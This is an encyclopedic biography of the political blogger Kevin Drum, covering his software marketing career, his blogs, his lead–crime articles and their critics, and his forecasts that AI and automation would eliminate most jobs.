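# Kevin Drum's career in software marketing and political blogging, and his writing on AI and jobs

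## How did a software marketing executive become a political blogger?

Kevin Drum (1958–2025) was an American political blogger and journalist who worked from his house in Irvine, California. He wrote first on his own site, then for two magazines, and finally on his own again. Hiltzik (2025), in *RIP Kevin Drum, nonpareil blogger on public policy, 1958-2025*, considered Drum's distaste for misused statistics unparalleled online. Readers also knew Drum for arguing that leaded petrol had increased violent crime, for posting cat pictures every Friday, and for predicting, from at least 2011, that artificial intelligence would take nearly all human jobs.

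### Two decades in technology

Drum grew up in Garden Grove, in Orange County, and went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in Pasadena to study mathematics. He told the OC Weekly in 2014 that you had to be really good at mathematics to succeed there, and "I wasn't really good." After two years he transferred to California State University, Long Beach, where his father taught speech and film history. He studied journalism and became city editor of the student newspaper, the Daily 49er. Newspapers were already cutting staff when he graduated in 1981, during a recession, though one local weekly almost hired him.

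Drum worked for RadioShack, a chain of electronics shops, and became manager of its Costa Mesa store in 1983. A local technology company then gave him a job writing user manuals, as Paul Glastris, the editor who later hired him, recalled in the Washington Monthly (2025). By the start of 1989, Drum was a product manager at Emulex, an Orange County maker of hardware that connected computers to terminals, disks and networks.

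In 1992 Drum joined Kofax Image Products, an Irvine company whose software turned paper documents into searchable computer files. When a bank or an insurer scanned application forms, Kofax's software ran the scanner, cleaned up the images, and read bar codes and printed text where it could. It then passed the results to a database under labels such as a customer's name or account number, so a clerk could call up the form on a screen. Drum rose to vice president of marketing, and in 2000 Kofax made him general manager of the unit responsible for Ascent, its line of bulk-scanning software. In 2001 he moved to Dicom New Ventures, the business-development arm of Kofax's parent company, the Dicom Group.

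By then he was sick of marketing, or at least of doing it for an employer. According to the OC Weekly, he quit in 2002 to become a marketing consultant. The break may have come around the turn of the year, since Drum described his high-tech career as running "through 2001" in a remark reprinted in Outside the Beltway's *Kevin Drum's 20th Blogiversary*. His real interest was politics, particularly dry subjects like the oil trade, election patterns and education policy.

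Drum's friends have traced his skills as a blogger to his education and earlier career. Hiltzik partly credits Caltech for his skill with numbers, while Glastris credits technical marketing for his ability to condense complicated material. Glastris's explanation seems the better one. Drum was modest about his mathematics, and writing manuals and then selling document scanning to banks would have given him a lot of practice at explaining dull subjects briefly.

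### The political blogosphere of 2002

Drum told Neff (2006), in *The Different Drum Rules*, that he began reading online political magazines in the summer of 2002, discovered blogs almost immediately, and started his own two or three days after reading his first. He thought the first was Kausfiles, the journalist Mickey Kaus's blog at the online magazine Slate.

A blog is a website of short dated posts, newest first, usually by one author and open to readers' comments. A page of Kausfiles from that August, Slate's *Will only Kausfiles defend the NYT* (2002), has most of the typical features of a blog. Kaus ends a paragraph about Al Gore's populism with the time, 2:30 P.M. Below it, under Friday 16 August, he joins "my fellow substance-starved bloggers" in linking to a piece by the writer Virginia Postrel on the gap between rich and poor countries.

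Starting a blog took little effort. *Blogging Gets Serious in 2001 With Warblogs and Movable Type* recounts that Blogger, a web service, already let people publish with one click, and that in October 2001 Ben and Mena Trott released Movable Type for people who wanted more control over how their pages looked and worked. By contrast, newspapers' opinion pages seemed "walled off" to the political scientist Drezner, who writes in *Kevin Drum, R.I.P* that he began blogging that September for roughly this reason.

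James Joyner, a conservative who started his own site a few months after Drum, writes in Outside the Beltway's *OTB at 20* (2023) that the usual post in this period was a link to an article, perhaps a short excerpt, and then a comment, often a snarky one. Very often the link led to another blogger. In April 2003, *Newt and Such* (Healy, 2003) linked to Drum's brief history of Newt Gingrich's career, then described a memory of reading *Doonesbury* at thirteen. That October, *Archives for 2003* (Cole, 2003) discussed a Calpundit post about Walter O'Malley, the owner who moved the Dodgers baseball team from Brooklyn to Los Angeles. Drum had been shocked that anyone would keep O'Malley out of the Hall of Fame over an old grudge.

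Unknown writers also found readers through links. The sites that later collected each day's posts did not exist yet, so bloggers went looking for one another, and each kept a "blogroll", a standing list of recommended blogs. Joyner recalls this in Outside the Beltway's *Kevin Drum's 10th Blogiversary*. A reader commenting on that post says their small blog drew fewer than a hundred visits a day until Drum linked to it, and then over a thousand.

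In an interview excerpted in Joyner's *Evolution of Blogging*, Drum later compared the early blogosphere to a book club, where friends discuss the same things as the big-time critics and nobody else notices. He added that few experts blogged then, apart from a fair number of lawyers and a few economists, so people could hold forth on any other subject without "a bunch of genuine experts barging into the discussion". The timing favored Drum, who was a marketing consultant from Irvine. By Joyner's account, specialists in terrorism and counterinsurgency were everywhere two or three years later.

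### What set Calpundit apart, and when it began

Drum named his blog Calpundit. Many early bloggers used names ending in "pundit." He expected to eventually have a few hundred readers at most, but he got thousands.

One reason was that Drum broke up his daily commentary with data he had crunched and graphed himself, as Bauerlein (2008) recalled when she brought him to Mother Jones. Neff called this sort of analysis unusual for the genre. Josh Marshall, who wrote the rival blog Talking Points Memo, admits in its *Remembering Kevin Drum* that the posts held more detail than he could take in, and that when Drum disagreed with him he knew to check his own work. The other reason was that Drum made his case without taking disagreement personally, which is why Joyner counts him among a handful of "reasonable liberals" whom conservative bloggers read. Much of this praise comes from tributes by people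 who liked him, and should be discounted a little. But Drum described himself similarly in 2006, as "a fairly ordinary FDR liberal" who mostly did analysis, with some snark, and didn't rant much.

Writers disagree about when he started. Glastris in the Washington Monthly and Tomasky, in *In Honor of Kevin Drum*, say 2001. Hiltzik and the OC Weekly say 2003. The best-supported date is August 2002, for several reasons:

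- Drum himself said the summer of 2002, and said it in 2006, when the event was four years old.
- Bauerlein counted Friday 22 August 2008 as his sixth anniversary as a blogger, which puts the first post on 22 August 2002.
- When Joyner congratulated him on twenty years of blogging, readers were discussing the search of Donald Trump's house at Mar-a-Lago, which took place in August 2022.
- Drezner remembers an encouraging email from "Calpundit" that reached him not long after September 2002.

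The Washington Monthly's website still carries old Calpundit posts, including Drum (2003), *HAPPY NEW YEAR!*, dated 1 January 2003. That fits badly with a start in 2003, unless Drum opened his blog on New Year's Day. The 2003 date probably reflects his move, early that year, from the free Blogspot service to his own web address. The case for 2001 is weaker still, since Drum wrote that by March 2003 he had been blogging "for only a few months". Only Bauerlein's count supports the exact day in August.

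### March 2003

Early in 2003 Drum was enjoying his digital camera. In *MORE PHOTO FUN*, posted on 3 February, Drum (2003) announced another new picture, "this time with one of my cats". But the photograph he later treated as the first went up on Friday 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion of Iraq. He recalled at Mother Jones (2013) that the world seemed full of troubles that day, and that he then looked outside and saw his cat Inkblot, who seemed to have everything worked out and was asleep. Four days later he posted pictures of both his cats and promised more, because digital photographs cost him "absolutely nothing", a line he reprinted in Mother Jones' *The Friday Cat Blogging Origin Story* (2013). The weekly feature began on Friday 14 March.

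Other bloggers copied Drum's cat posts, and by October 2004 the New York Times was writing about the custom. Patheos' *Kevin Drum was a mensch* (2025) argues that people who were calling one another traitors over Iraq could still be nice about the cat, which made it a bit easier to listen. It offers Cole, a right-wing supporter of the war who ended up on the left, as an example, but only with a "maybe". Drum claimed less, telling the OC Weekly that the comments under the cat posts were friendly and that people could be "very clever and decent" once they got off politics.

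On Saturday 8 March, the day after the picture of Inkblot, Drum stopped supporting the war. United Nations nuclear inspectors had just revealed that documents purporting to show Saddam Hussein trying to buy uranium from Niger were forged. Drum had been wavering for weeks and had decided that one more thing would change his mind. The forgeries did, he wrote in a post that he quoted ten years later at Mother Jones (2013). He wrote that if the intelligence behind the war came from people capable of such a mistake, it was time "to take a deep breath and back off".

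Other bloggers asked what had taken him so long, and he answered them in *WHY?*, now on the Washington Monthly's site. He had known that the link to al-Qaeda was bunk, but he believed the world would be better off without Saddam. Tony Blair's support had also reassured him, because he thought Blair was sincere and had seen the same intelligence as George W. Bush. But he could no longer stand the company of other war supporters. He quoted one pro-war blogger who had called other countries' leaders "midgets", and he wrote that his wife had told him over lunch that America no longer seemed to be the country it used to be.

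Readers wrote that the post sounded like dislike of people rather than an argument about the war. Drum agreed that it "shouldn't be taken too literally" and explained his reasoning. He had backed the war as a first step towards a better Middle East, but he argued that the United States could not build that alone and that Bush's approach would make the effort fail. The next day he cited as evidence a plan for an American military governor, a presidential speech full of platitudes, and testimony from Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, that he thought fanciful. He wrote that Saddam's direct threat to the United States was marginal and that, without a serious effort at democracy, the war wasn't worth the damage to collective security.

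All of those were objections to how Bush was running the war, and a more competent administration could have met most of them. By 2005 Drum had a different reason for opposing it. He told the political theorist Norman Geras that he should have opposed the war from the start, because the idea was unsound and would have failed even in capable hands. In 2013 he said, "The war was a bad idea, full stop". He also tried to explain why he had supported it, though he warned that he had trouble remembering. He was new to blogging, he had never thought much about when military force is justified, and Kenneth Pollack's book making the liberal case for invasion had impressed him. (He gave its title as *The Gathering Storm*, which is a book by Churchill; Pollack's is *The Threatening Storm*.) Looking back, he was most surprised by how few other people had changed their minds.

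### The Washington Monthly's offer

Marshall was one blogger who did shift that weekend. In Talking Points Memo's *Editors' Blog* (2003), he was looking for a way for the administration to "declare 'victory'" credibly and avoid the disaster he saw coming. He wrote the blog on the side while working as a senior editor at the Washington Monthly, a small magazine about politics and government. Early in 2004 Glastris, the magazine's editor in chief, called to ask him to bring Talking Points Memo there and work on it full time. Marshall said he would rather stay independent and see what he could make of it, but that if Glastris wanted a blogger, he should look at Kevin Drum's blog, Calpundit.

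Marshall can't have based his recommendation much on personal acquaintance, since he was not sure, when Drum died, that the two had ever met. Glastris followed it up and made Drum an offer. The new blog, Political Animal, was running by March 2004 according to Neff, or April according to Glastris. In Outside the Beltway's *CalPundit Goes to Washington*, Joyner called it "long-anticipated", congratulated Drum on "the paying gig" and noted that the magazine had put the blog at the centre of its home page. Drum kept Calpundit for personal posts and went on living in Irvine. The job was to last only through the November election.

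## What did he do at the Washington Monthly, Mother Jones and his own site?

Drum worked at the Washington Monthly for almost four years after the November election. Each day he scanned the newspapers and other blogs and wrote about a dozen posts on whatever interested him. Glastris recalls in the Washington Monthly that some were short essays with a full argument and others were a few sentences and a link. In many posts, Drum explained a research paper relevant to the news, in fields as different as health-care economics and the history of counterinsurgency.

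In *Blogger Moving Up Front*, a writer for the journalism institute Poynter called the blog's place on the magazine's front page "truly amazing", credited the move with thousands of new visitors, and predicted a booming market in bloggers. Glastris says traffic "soared" under Drum, though he gives no figures, and stayed high under the bloggers who succeeded him. So readers had probably picked up the habit of checking the site several times a day, and didn't come only for Drum.

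### Checking claims with charts

Drum had been making charts since Calpundit, and they became his usual way of testing a claim. A teacher of research methods describes the pattern in *A remembrance of Kevin Drum and his time-series charts*. When Drum read that something had never been worse, he would look for a statistic that measured it, adjust any dollar amounts for inflation, and plot the result over time, which often showed little change.

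In a post from his later years at Mother Jones, Drum discussed a Washington Post report that offered six explanations for rising suicide, including the severe recession of the previous decade. He plotted the rate among men in three-year blocks. It rose most from 2005 to 2008, before the recession could have had much effect, and least from 2011 to 2014, after years of hardship. You would expect the opposite if hardship were to blame.

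This doesn't show what caused the rise, and Drum didn't claim that it did. A national average can also look fine while housing in San Francisco becomes unaffordable, and Drum often didn't say where he had found his data. But the method takes little effort and helps rule out a lot of bad explanations.

### The move to Mother Jones

Drum told readers in CBS News' *Moving Time* that leaving the Monthly was "something of a bittersweet moment". In CBS News' *My Last Post*, he handed the Political Animal blog to the bloggers Steve Benen and Hilzoy. He started at Mother Jones the next day, Friday 22 August 2008. He already wrote for the magazine fairly regularly, and Bauerlein wanted a blogger to complement its investigative reporters.

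He had little to do with those reporters. Ben Dreyfuss, who joined in 2013 to run the magazine's social media, recalls in *Kevin Drum was forced out of Mother Jones* (2025) that Drum wrote a few features a year and otherwise blogged from Orange County with no editorial supervision. Dreyfuss began promoting the posts as part of a plan to triple the site's readership. He says this made Drum, whose blog had been on a back page, the site's most visible columnist, and that Drum's main complaint was what the new readers did to his comment section.

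### The case against lead

When Drum left Mother Jones, he called his 2013 article on lead the most important piece he had written there. *America's Real Criminal Element* (Drum, 2013) questioned whether Mayor Rudy Giuliani's policing deserved the credit it usually got for the 75 percent fall in New York's violent crime between its 1990 peak and 2010. Crime had already dropped 12 percent when Giuliani took office, and other cities had done about as well without him, with falls of 70 percent in Dallas and 78 percent in Los Angeles. Drum also found a problem with each of the rival theories. For example, crime had kept falling through an economic slump, and it had fallen in the 1990s while the number of young men rose.

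Drum supported the lead–crime hypothesis, which is that childhood exposure to lead, largely from petrol, drove much of the rise and fall of violent crime in the late twentieth century. Oil companies added tetraethyl lead to petrol to stop engines knocking. According to the hypothesis, small children took in lead from exhaust fumes, it damaged their developing brains, and some of them became violent in their late teens and twenties.

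Rick Nevin, an economist who had been working on the costs of removing lead paint, provided the first evidence in 2000. Lead emissions from cars nearly quadrupled between the early 1940s and the early 1970s, then fell sharply. Violent crime rose from the 1960s through the 1980s and began to fall in the early 1990s. When Nevin shifted the lead curve forward by 23 years, it explained 90 percent of the variation in violent crime.

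Drum admitted that a single correlation like this proves little, since sales of vinyl records also rose and then fell. He needed cases where lead had changed at different speeds or at different times, and he had several:

- **States.** Jessica Wolpaw Reyes, an economist, spent months cold-calling for state-level data on leaded petrol. Crime fell quickly in the states that gave it up quickly and slowly in those that gave it up slowly. Reyes, in *Environmental Policy as Social Policy?*, estimated an elasticity of about 0.8, meaning that a 10 percent cut in lead brought roughly an 8 percent cut in violent crime.
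- **Countries.** Nevin compared the curves in eight more countries, from Finland to New Zealand, and got a close match each time. Drum asked whether he had ever found a country that didn't fit. "Not one," Nevin said.
- **Cities.** Howard Mielke and Sammy Zahran found a good fit in all six American cities that had data going back to the 1950s.
- **People.** Researchers in Cincinnati had followed about 300 children for more than thirty years. Brain scans showed that those with high early exposure had lost grey matter in the prefrontal cortex, which helps control aggression and impulses. Studies that followed children from the womb to adulthood also linked higher lead levels to more arrests for violent crime.

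He then estimated that a clean-up that replaced old windows and treated contaminated soil would cost about $20 billion a year for twenty years. He put the benefits at around $200 billion a year, of which $150 billion came from an assumed 10 percent drop in crime and most of the rest from higher IQs and earnings.

The article drew more than 17,000 Facebook likes in its first week, according to Knight Science Journalism. Washington Monthly's *Shorter Kevin Drum* (2013) called it "a model of science/policy journalism". It described the benefit figures as "mostly hand-waving" but accepted that the benefits would far exceed the costs.

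Nevin's 90 percent figure measures how closely one curve tracks another, not the share of crime that lead caused. Two curves that each rise and fall once will often track closely if you can choose the lag between them. Yet the article displayed a line attributing possibly 90 percent of the crime wave and its later decline to petrol lead, which most people would take as the share that lead caused.

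### Manzi's criticism and Drum's answer

Jim Manzi, a conservative commentator who writes about statistics, went after the Reyes study within days. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Drum, Lead And Crime* (2013), he praised Reyes as a diligent analyst but compared her regression to "reading tea leaves". States that gave up leaded petrol quickly may have differed from the others in many ways that also affect crime, and a statistical model can adjust only for the differences somebody thought to measure. Manzi didn't think this was enough to justify spending $400 billion. Reihan Salam, who summarized the exchange in National Review, thought that Drum and Reyes had a strong case but that the remaining doubt should count when the government chose between uses for the money. (Salam favored spending more on lead anyway.)

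Drum replied that the Reyes paper was "just one confirming piece in an ocean of evidence", in a post that The Dish's *Drum, Lead And Crime, Ctd* (2013) quotes at length. He pointed to the brain scans, the studies of individual children, and the high lead levels in the teeth of violent prisoners. He also conceded that he had structured the article badly. He had opened with the population studies "mainly for narrative purposes", and said that if he wrote it again he would begin with the evidence about individuals.

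That was a good answer to the charge that everything depended on Reyes. It was weaker on the size of the effect, because brain scans can show that lead makes people more impulsive but not how much of a national crime wave it produced. Drum needed the population studies for that. He was also in an awkward position, because his article had cast doubt on the rival theories by citing Manzi's own book on how poorly econometrics explains crime.

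Angry Bear's *Jim Manzi Disappoints on the Devastation of Lead and Crime* (2013) agreed with Drum about lead but argued that he had been too easy on Manzi by not pressing him on Nevin's nine-country evidence, which Manzi had ignored.

### What later research found

Drum kept collecting studies of lead exposure, and in a later Mother Jones post he praised one by Stephen Billings and Kevin Schnepel as "especially incisive". North Carolina had tested children's blood for lead and retested those above the federal guideline. Only children who were above it both times got help to reduce their exposure, so the researchers could compare them with children who were above it only once.

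He made a weaker choice in 2016, when he promoted a study of St Louis under the headline "Crime in St. Louis: It's Lead, Baby, Lead". In *Can a census-tract-level regression analysis untangle correlation between lead and crime?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2016) doubted the study's statistics because the districts with more lead also had more poverty, though he said he had no idea about the effects of lead.

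The most serious challenge was a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis* (Higney, Hanley and Moro, 2022) gathered 542 estimates from 24 studies and found strong signs of publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones. If researchers published everything, the estimates from small, imprecise studies would scatter evenly around the true effect. Here too few fell on the low side, so the published average was too high.

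After correcting for this, they put the elasticity at 0.09 in the final version, as Higney (2023) summarizes in *Life Unleaded*. That is about a ninth of Reyes's estimate. On this basis, the removal of lead accounted for between 7 and 28 percent of the fall in American homicide. In the January 2022 version, they also looked separately at the studies with the most careful designs, which use outside changes in exposure much as an experiment would, and found an average effect close to zero.

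However, there were few of those careful studies. The Manhattan Institute noted in a 2021 review that most research on lead and crime used "much simpler and less compelling" designs. That weakens the case for a large effect, but it also means the near-zero average is based on little evidence.

### Drum's response

Drum first wrote about the meta-analysis in May 2021, when it was still a working paper, on Jabberwocking, the independent blog he had started that February. In *Has the Lead-Crime Hypothesis Been Debunked?*, he warned that he couldn't judge the method and had been waiting for someone qualified to do it. By his count, 22 of the 24 studies had found a positive link. He suggested that negative results might be missing because lead really did have a large effect, in which case the studies would cluster around a high value and few would fall below zero. But he added in a footnote that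 they didn't cluster that way. He also wrote that it would be "a serious setback" if most European countries turned out to show little correlation.

He returned to the subject in December 2022, after the economist Tyler Cowen discussed the paper in Marginal Revolution's *Does reducing lead exposure limit crime?* (2022) and said that his own belief in the hypothesis was weakening. (The abstract Cowen quoted came from an earlier version, which gave the range as 0 to 36 percent.) Drum replied on Jabberwocking that publication bias was probably real, but he doubted that it was large, because a study of lead and crime can take years and few researchers would discard one because its result was dull. He also objected that the paper relied heavily on homicide, which is rare and therefore noisy, and that it seemed to ignore the rise in crime during the 1960s and 1970s.

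Those two objections are mostly mistaken. Higney and colleagues pooled studies of every kind of crime and found no evidence that the effect differed between homicide, violent crime and non-violent crime. They also did not exclude studies of the earlier decades. They used the fall in homicide only to illustrate what their average would mean.

His better point was that the best evidence follows individuals over time. He listed five such projects, two of them missing from the meta-analysis, and wrote that all five showed roughly the expected increase in crime. This overstated the evidence. One of the five followed children born in a New Zealand city in the early 1970s, when leaded petrol exposed rich and poor alike, so poverty couldn't be mistaken for an effect of lead. Duke University's fact sheet on the 553 children who had lead tests advises concentrating on the consequences for health "rather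 than consequences for crime". A later review of 17 studies of individuals, described in Scimex's *Early-life lead exposure may increase the risk of criminal behaviour later*, also had mixed results, with several studies finding a link with arrests and others finding none.

By January 2023 Drum was stressing how narrow the claim was. In a post quoted in The Daily Howler's *Did exposure to lead result in more crime?* (2023), he wrote that the hypothesis was "not a general explanation for crime" but only a theory of the unusual postwar rise and fall, up to about 2010. Cowen was uneasy that lead, in Drum's account, explained little beyond this one episode. In Marginal Revolution's *Lead and violence* (2023), he observed that the factors that explain why America is richer than it was in the Stone Age also explain why it is richer than Albania.

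Lead probably contributed to the crime wave, and a tenth or a quarter of the fall in homicide would be a lot for one pollutant. That is still far below 90 percent, and Drum never really addressed the gap. His policy proposal is stronger than his historical argument. Even without the $150 billion for reduced crime, his figures leave perhaps $60 billion a year in higher earnings against a cost of $20 billion.

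### The post about homelessness

In July 2017 Drum wrote about a study that traced some of the public's attitudes toward homeless people to disgust. "No kidding," he replied. He wrote that about half of homeless people had a mental illness and a third abused alcohol or drugs, so anyone would "be crazy not to have a reflexive disgust" of them.

Piston, one of the researchers, objected that Drum had "profoundly misinterpreted" the work, and the Intercept took up the complaint on 1 August. The researchers argued that news coverage often portrays homeless people as unclean or diseased, and that this sets off the disgust. Piston accused Drum of citing the research as proof that homeless people are inherently disgusting, and so of repeating "the very problem in journalism our research was trying to solve".

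Piston was right on the main point. The study offered a cause for the disgust, but Drum treated the disgust as a sensible reaction that needed no explanation. Drum added the statistics in the post himself, and they don't support the conclusion, since most people don't think disgust is the right response to mental illness. The lapse was odd for someone who spent so much of his time correcting other people's readings of research.

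### Leaving Mother Jones

Doctors diagnosed Drum in 2014 with multiple myeloma, an incurable cancer of the bone marrow. He kept blogging and covered his treatment in much the same detail as his other subjects, giving dates, doses and results. He especially disliked dexamethasone, a steroid he called the "Evil Dex".

In January 2021 he announced in Mother Jones (2021) that he would leave at the end of the month. He wrote that his cancer was no worse, but that chemotherapy and "the dex" together kept getting harder to bear, and he no longer felt able to work normal hours. Bauerlein and Clara Jeffery, who ran the magazine, had urged him to stay and do whatever he could, but he preferred to go "before it's forced on me". He had made the decision in early December and stayed to see Donald Trump out of office.

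His final Mother Jones post, *So Long, And Thanks For All the Pixels* (2021), went up on 31 January. He called the job a dream and said he would keep doing it for free because he could afford to. He opened his own site, Jabberwocking, on the morning of 1 February and promised "charts and cats".

Dreyfuss, who was the magazine's editorial director by 2020, tells a different story. He says that younger staff who had never met Drum hated his politics and tone, and that their union complained about him constantly. When Drum wrote in a post about the Korean film *Parasite* that he disliked subtitles, the anger spread from Twitter to the office chat, and Dreyfuss asked him to write a second post explaining himself. According to Dreyfuss, the younger staff forced Drum out. They didn't know that he had refused every pay rise and asked the magazine to spend the money on its junior writing fellows.

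Dreyfuss saw the complaints firsthand, and there's little reason to doubt them. He also had grievances against the magazine's leaders. Drezner reports that when Dreyfuss once raised these with Drum, Drum answered only, "They have to do what they have to do," which could mean a lot or nothing. Drum's illness, the reason he gave at the time, is enough to explain why he left, though the hostility may have made the decision easier.

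### The last posts and the obituaries

Drum kept up Jabberwocking for four years and regularly reported on his health there. On 12 February 2025 he wrote that his pneumonia was worsening and that he was "fading fast", and asked his readers to "take care of Donald Trump for me". In his last post, on 4 March, he wrote that everything was getting worse and that he felt terrible, according to Hiltzik. He died on Friday 7 March, aged 66, and his wife Marian told his readers the following Monday.

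Dayen, of the American Prospect, credited Drum's charts with starting "an entire genre of data-driven political and policy analysis". Keith Humphreys, a Stanford psychologist and blogger, told Glastris that Drum deserved a Pulitzer Prize but didn't win one because he wrote for the "wrong outlets". Drezner thought Drum's article on lead was one of the most persuasive magazine essays he had ever read.

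Several of them added that they hadn't always agreed with him. Joyner had said so as early as 2008, writing in *Kevin Drum at Mother Jones* that he disagreed with Drum on much but still thought there was no better blogger. Some of Drum's readers objected more sharply. When he used three charts to answer a young person's complaint about wars, health care and infrastructure, a commenter told him that a trend line wouldn't persuade anyone who didn't already agree, and that a progressive should be asking how things could be better.

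Marshall had doubts about lead. He writes in Talking Points Memo that the curves seemed to line up, but that his academic training had taught him to distrust any explanation with a single cause. He took the idea seriously because Drum was convinced. Evidence since then has supported his distrust of a single cause.

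## How did AI and automation become a recurring theme for him?

Drum's earliest known post on AI and automation dates from January 2011, when IBM's question-answering program Watson was about to compete on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* He expected trouble from such machines in "another decade or two". A month later, in Mother Jones' *Needed* (2011), he wrote that even leaving AI aside "we're barely halfway into the computer revolution", because people mostly used computers to automate things they had always done. By May 2013 he had, by his own account, blogged about robots "a fair amount".

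Drum doesn't seem to have connected his interest in AI and automation to his years of selling software that took over some of the work of filing clerks. He didn't mention his old career when he introduced his first long essay on robots in 2013, or in his second one in 2017, where the people he cited from the software industry were Bill Gates and Elon Musk.

### Filling Lake Michigan

The first essay, *Welcome, Robot Overlords. Please Don't Fire Us?* (Drum, 2013), appeared in Mother Jones that May. Drum argued that true AI, his term for software that can do anything a human brain can do, was only a few decades away and would put most people out of work.

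He explained his main difficulty in a blog post introducing the essay, Mother Jones' *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?* (2013). People kept asking him for examples of AI, but it didn't exist yet, and he could offer only Watson and driverless cars, which seemed like "pretty weak tea". So he borrowed the futurist Ray Kurzweil's analogy of a chessboard on which the number of grains doubles with each square, leaving nearly all the grain on the back half, and replaced the chessboard with Lake Michigan.

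Drum put the power of the human brain at about 10 petaflops, or 10 quadrillion calculations per second. Wood (2013), in *Your Brain = Lake Michigan*, reports that he treated this as equal to the volume of Lake Michigan in fluid ounces. In the thought experiment, one fluid ounce of water is poured into the empty lake, and the amount then keeps doubling. The magazine made an animation of the lake filling up. Kotak, in *Prashant Kotak's Shortform*, remembers that the water doubled every 18 months and the lake was full in 2025.

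Working backwards from 2025, when the lake is full, shows why nobody would notice the water for decades. The lake is half full in the middle of 2023 and a tenth full in 2020. Ten doublings take fifteen years and multiply the water by about a thousand. The full lake has an average depth of 279 feet, so in 2010 the water is around three inches deep, and in 1995 it is about as deep as a sheet of paper is thick. Filling the lake from a single ounce takes about 57 doublings, so the filling would have to start around 1940, when engineers were building the first electronic computers.

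The Daily Beast's *The Robots Are Coming!* (2013) quotes Drum describing the history of computing the same way. Computers had gone from a trillionth of a brain's power to a billionth, then a millionth, and by then a thousandth, which was still "not much more than the computing power of a hamster". He thought people should expect to see unimpressive examples like Watson shortly before true AI.

The numbers don't quite match, since Lake Michigan holds about 170 quadrillion fluid ounces, not 10 quadrillion. This hardly matters, because a seventeenfold error is only about four doublings, or six years. Even if the brain turned out to be a thousand times more powerful than Drum thought, the date would be just fifteen years later, so long as the doubling continued.

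But that is a big condition, because three inches of water in 2010 looks the same whether somebody will keep pouring or is about to stop. The analogy is a good answer to people who thought AI must be far off because the examples were feeble, but it isn't evidence that AI was close.

### 2025 or 2040?

Drum discussed the essay on the radio programme Marketplace Tech on 16 May. The summary on the programme's website (Marketplace, 2013) mistakenly stated that he thought robots would be smart enough "to take almost all of our jobs" by 2025. According to Wood, writing on the same website, 2025 was when an average computer would have the raw capacity of a brain.

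Drum expected mass job losses to come later than a computer with the power of a brain. In the essay he wrote of mass unemployment "starting in 2030 or so", and The Daily Beast summarized him as predicting a robot paradise by 2040. Birch (2013), in *When robots do the work*, also gave a rough date of 2040 for robots replacing most workers. In his blog post, Drum said that "a big chunk of the world" would be permanently unemployed in two or three decades. He was therefore allowing about fifteen years between such a computer and software that could do most people's jobs.

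### Five early signs

Drum also thought that automation had been affecting the economy slightly since about 2000. He asked what you would expect to see if computers were already shifting income from workers to the owners of capital, and he listed five trends:

1. A smaller share of the population has a job.
2. There are fewer job openings than in the past.
3. Middle-class incomes flatten as more people compete for fewer jobs.
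4. Companies stockpile cash and invest less in new products and factories, because they expect weaker sales.
5. The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, declines.

He called these "the five horsemen of the robotic apocalypse" and said that all five had already appeared. The labour share, for example, had been stable at around 70 percent until a decade earlier, when it began to fall. He admitted that most of the trends had several causes, including an aging population and the financial crisis, and he expected the labour share to recover a bit when the economy did.

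On his blog, he wrote more bluntly, "Do I prove this? Not by a mile," and added that he had meant the piece as provocation. The magazine's readers, however, saw a line under the headline saying that smart machines would "definitely take our jobs, and sooner than you think". Siegel (2013) copied that line in *Welcome, Robot Overlords. Please don't fire us?* on the robotics site Robohub.

"Not by a mile" was right, because Drum's evidence on automation was five national trends over roughly the same decade, and a decade that was bad for workers for reasons other than automation could have produced all five. When he wrote about lead, he had at least compared states and countries.

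Scott Winship, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, attacked the essay later in 2013 in Brookings' *For the Last Time, Robots Do NOT Cause Unemployment*. He accused Drum of "technophobia" and argued that the declines were less severe than Drum believed or, in some cases, had not happened. He pointed out that between 1964 and 2007, the speed of the fastest computer increased a billionfold, yet median household income rose by about 75 percent and unemployment in 2007 was no higher than 5 percent.

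Most of that period came before 2000, when Drum's trends begin, so it does little to undermine them. Winship also cited figures that fit Drum's dates fairly well. The share of workers in high-wage jobs grew faster than the share in low-wage jobs in every decade from 1950 to 2000, but the pattern reversed from 2000 to 2007.

Winship had a better argument about the future. Drum had conceded that after power looms put weavers out of work, later workers had jobs "no one could have imagined", and Winship replied that we still can't imagine what work will look like in a few decades. He added that if machines cut the demand for labour by a quarter, everybody might work a quarter less, rather than a quarter of workers losing their jobs. But people paid by the hour would then lose a quarter of their income unless their wages rose, and Drum's main worry was that the gains would go to whoever owned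 the robots.

The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, argued in a report on media coverage of a 2017 study of robots that weak job and wage growth came from deliberate policy on globalization, collective bargaining, labour standards and unemployment. It saw little evidence for blaming technology. This is a serious problem for the five trends, since weaker unions could also flatten wages and lower the labour share, and Drum had no way to tell the two explanations apart.

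Drum did answer a sceptic who made a similar complaint, that worrying about future automation was a way of ignoring the bad jobs people had now. In Mother Jones' *Artificial Intelligence Is Coming Whether You Like It Or Not*, he replied that it "really doesn't matter" if AI distracts people from some other problem. That is a fair defence of his forecast, because whether AI arrives doesn't depend on what else is wrong, but it doesn't support the claim that automation had already been hurting workers since 2000.

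### The 2017 timetable

Drum returned to the subject at length in Mother Jones in October 2017. He recalled that somebody at his mother's house the previous Christmas had wondered why erasers are pink. He asked Google on his phone and learned half a second later that the color came from the Italian pumice one manufacturer had used. Only a few years earlier, Watson had needed a bedroom-sized computer to answer such questions.

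"Sometime in the next 40 years, robots are going to take your job," he wrote. By robots he meant any machine or program that could do a person's work. He expected routine work to go first, both physical, such as driving trucks, and cognitive, such as processing a company's bills. Such work employed nearly half the American labour force, and he thought it could all be gone by the mid-2030s. Surgeons, novelists, construction workers and police officers would follow in the 2040s. Nearly all normal jobs would have disappeared by about 2060, roughly twenty years later than he had predicted in the first essay.

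Drum based these dates on a survey of machine-learning researchers by a team from Oxford and Yale. Its main estimate was a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Drum made this sound more certain by leaving out the odds and writing that by 2060 AI "will be capable of performing any task currently done by humans".

The same researchers thought it could take another century for every job to disappear. Drum mentioned this but called it "hardly any solace", because he believed normal jobs would be gone once AI could do anything a normal person can do. The experts he was relying on hadn't drawn that conclusion. The wording of the survey's questions probably explains part of the gap, but he should have explained why he trusted one answer and not the other.

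He also cited a forecast by the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers as "saying much the same" about routine work. The firm had estimated that 38 percent of American jobs were "at high risk of automation" by the early 2030s, which is a much weaker claim than that they will disappear.

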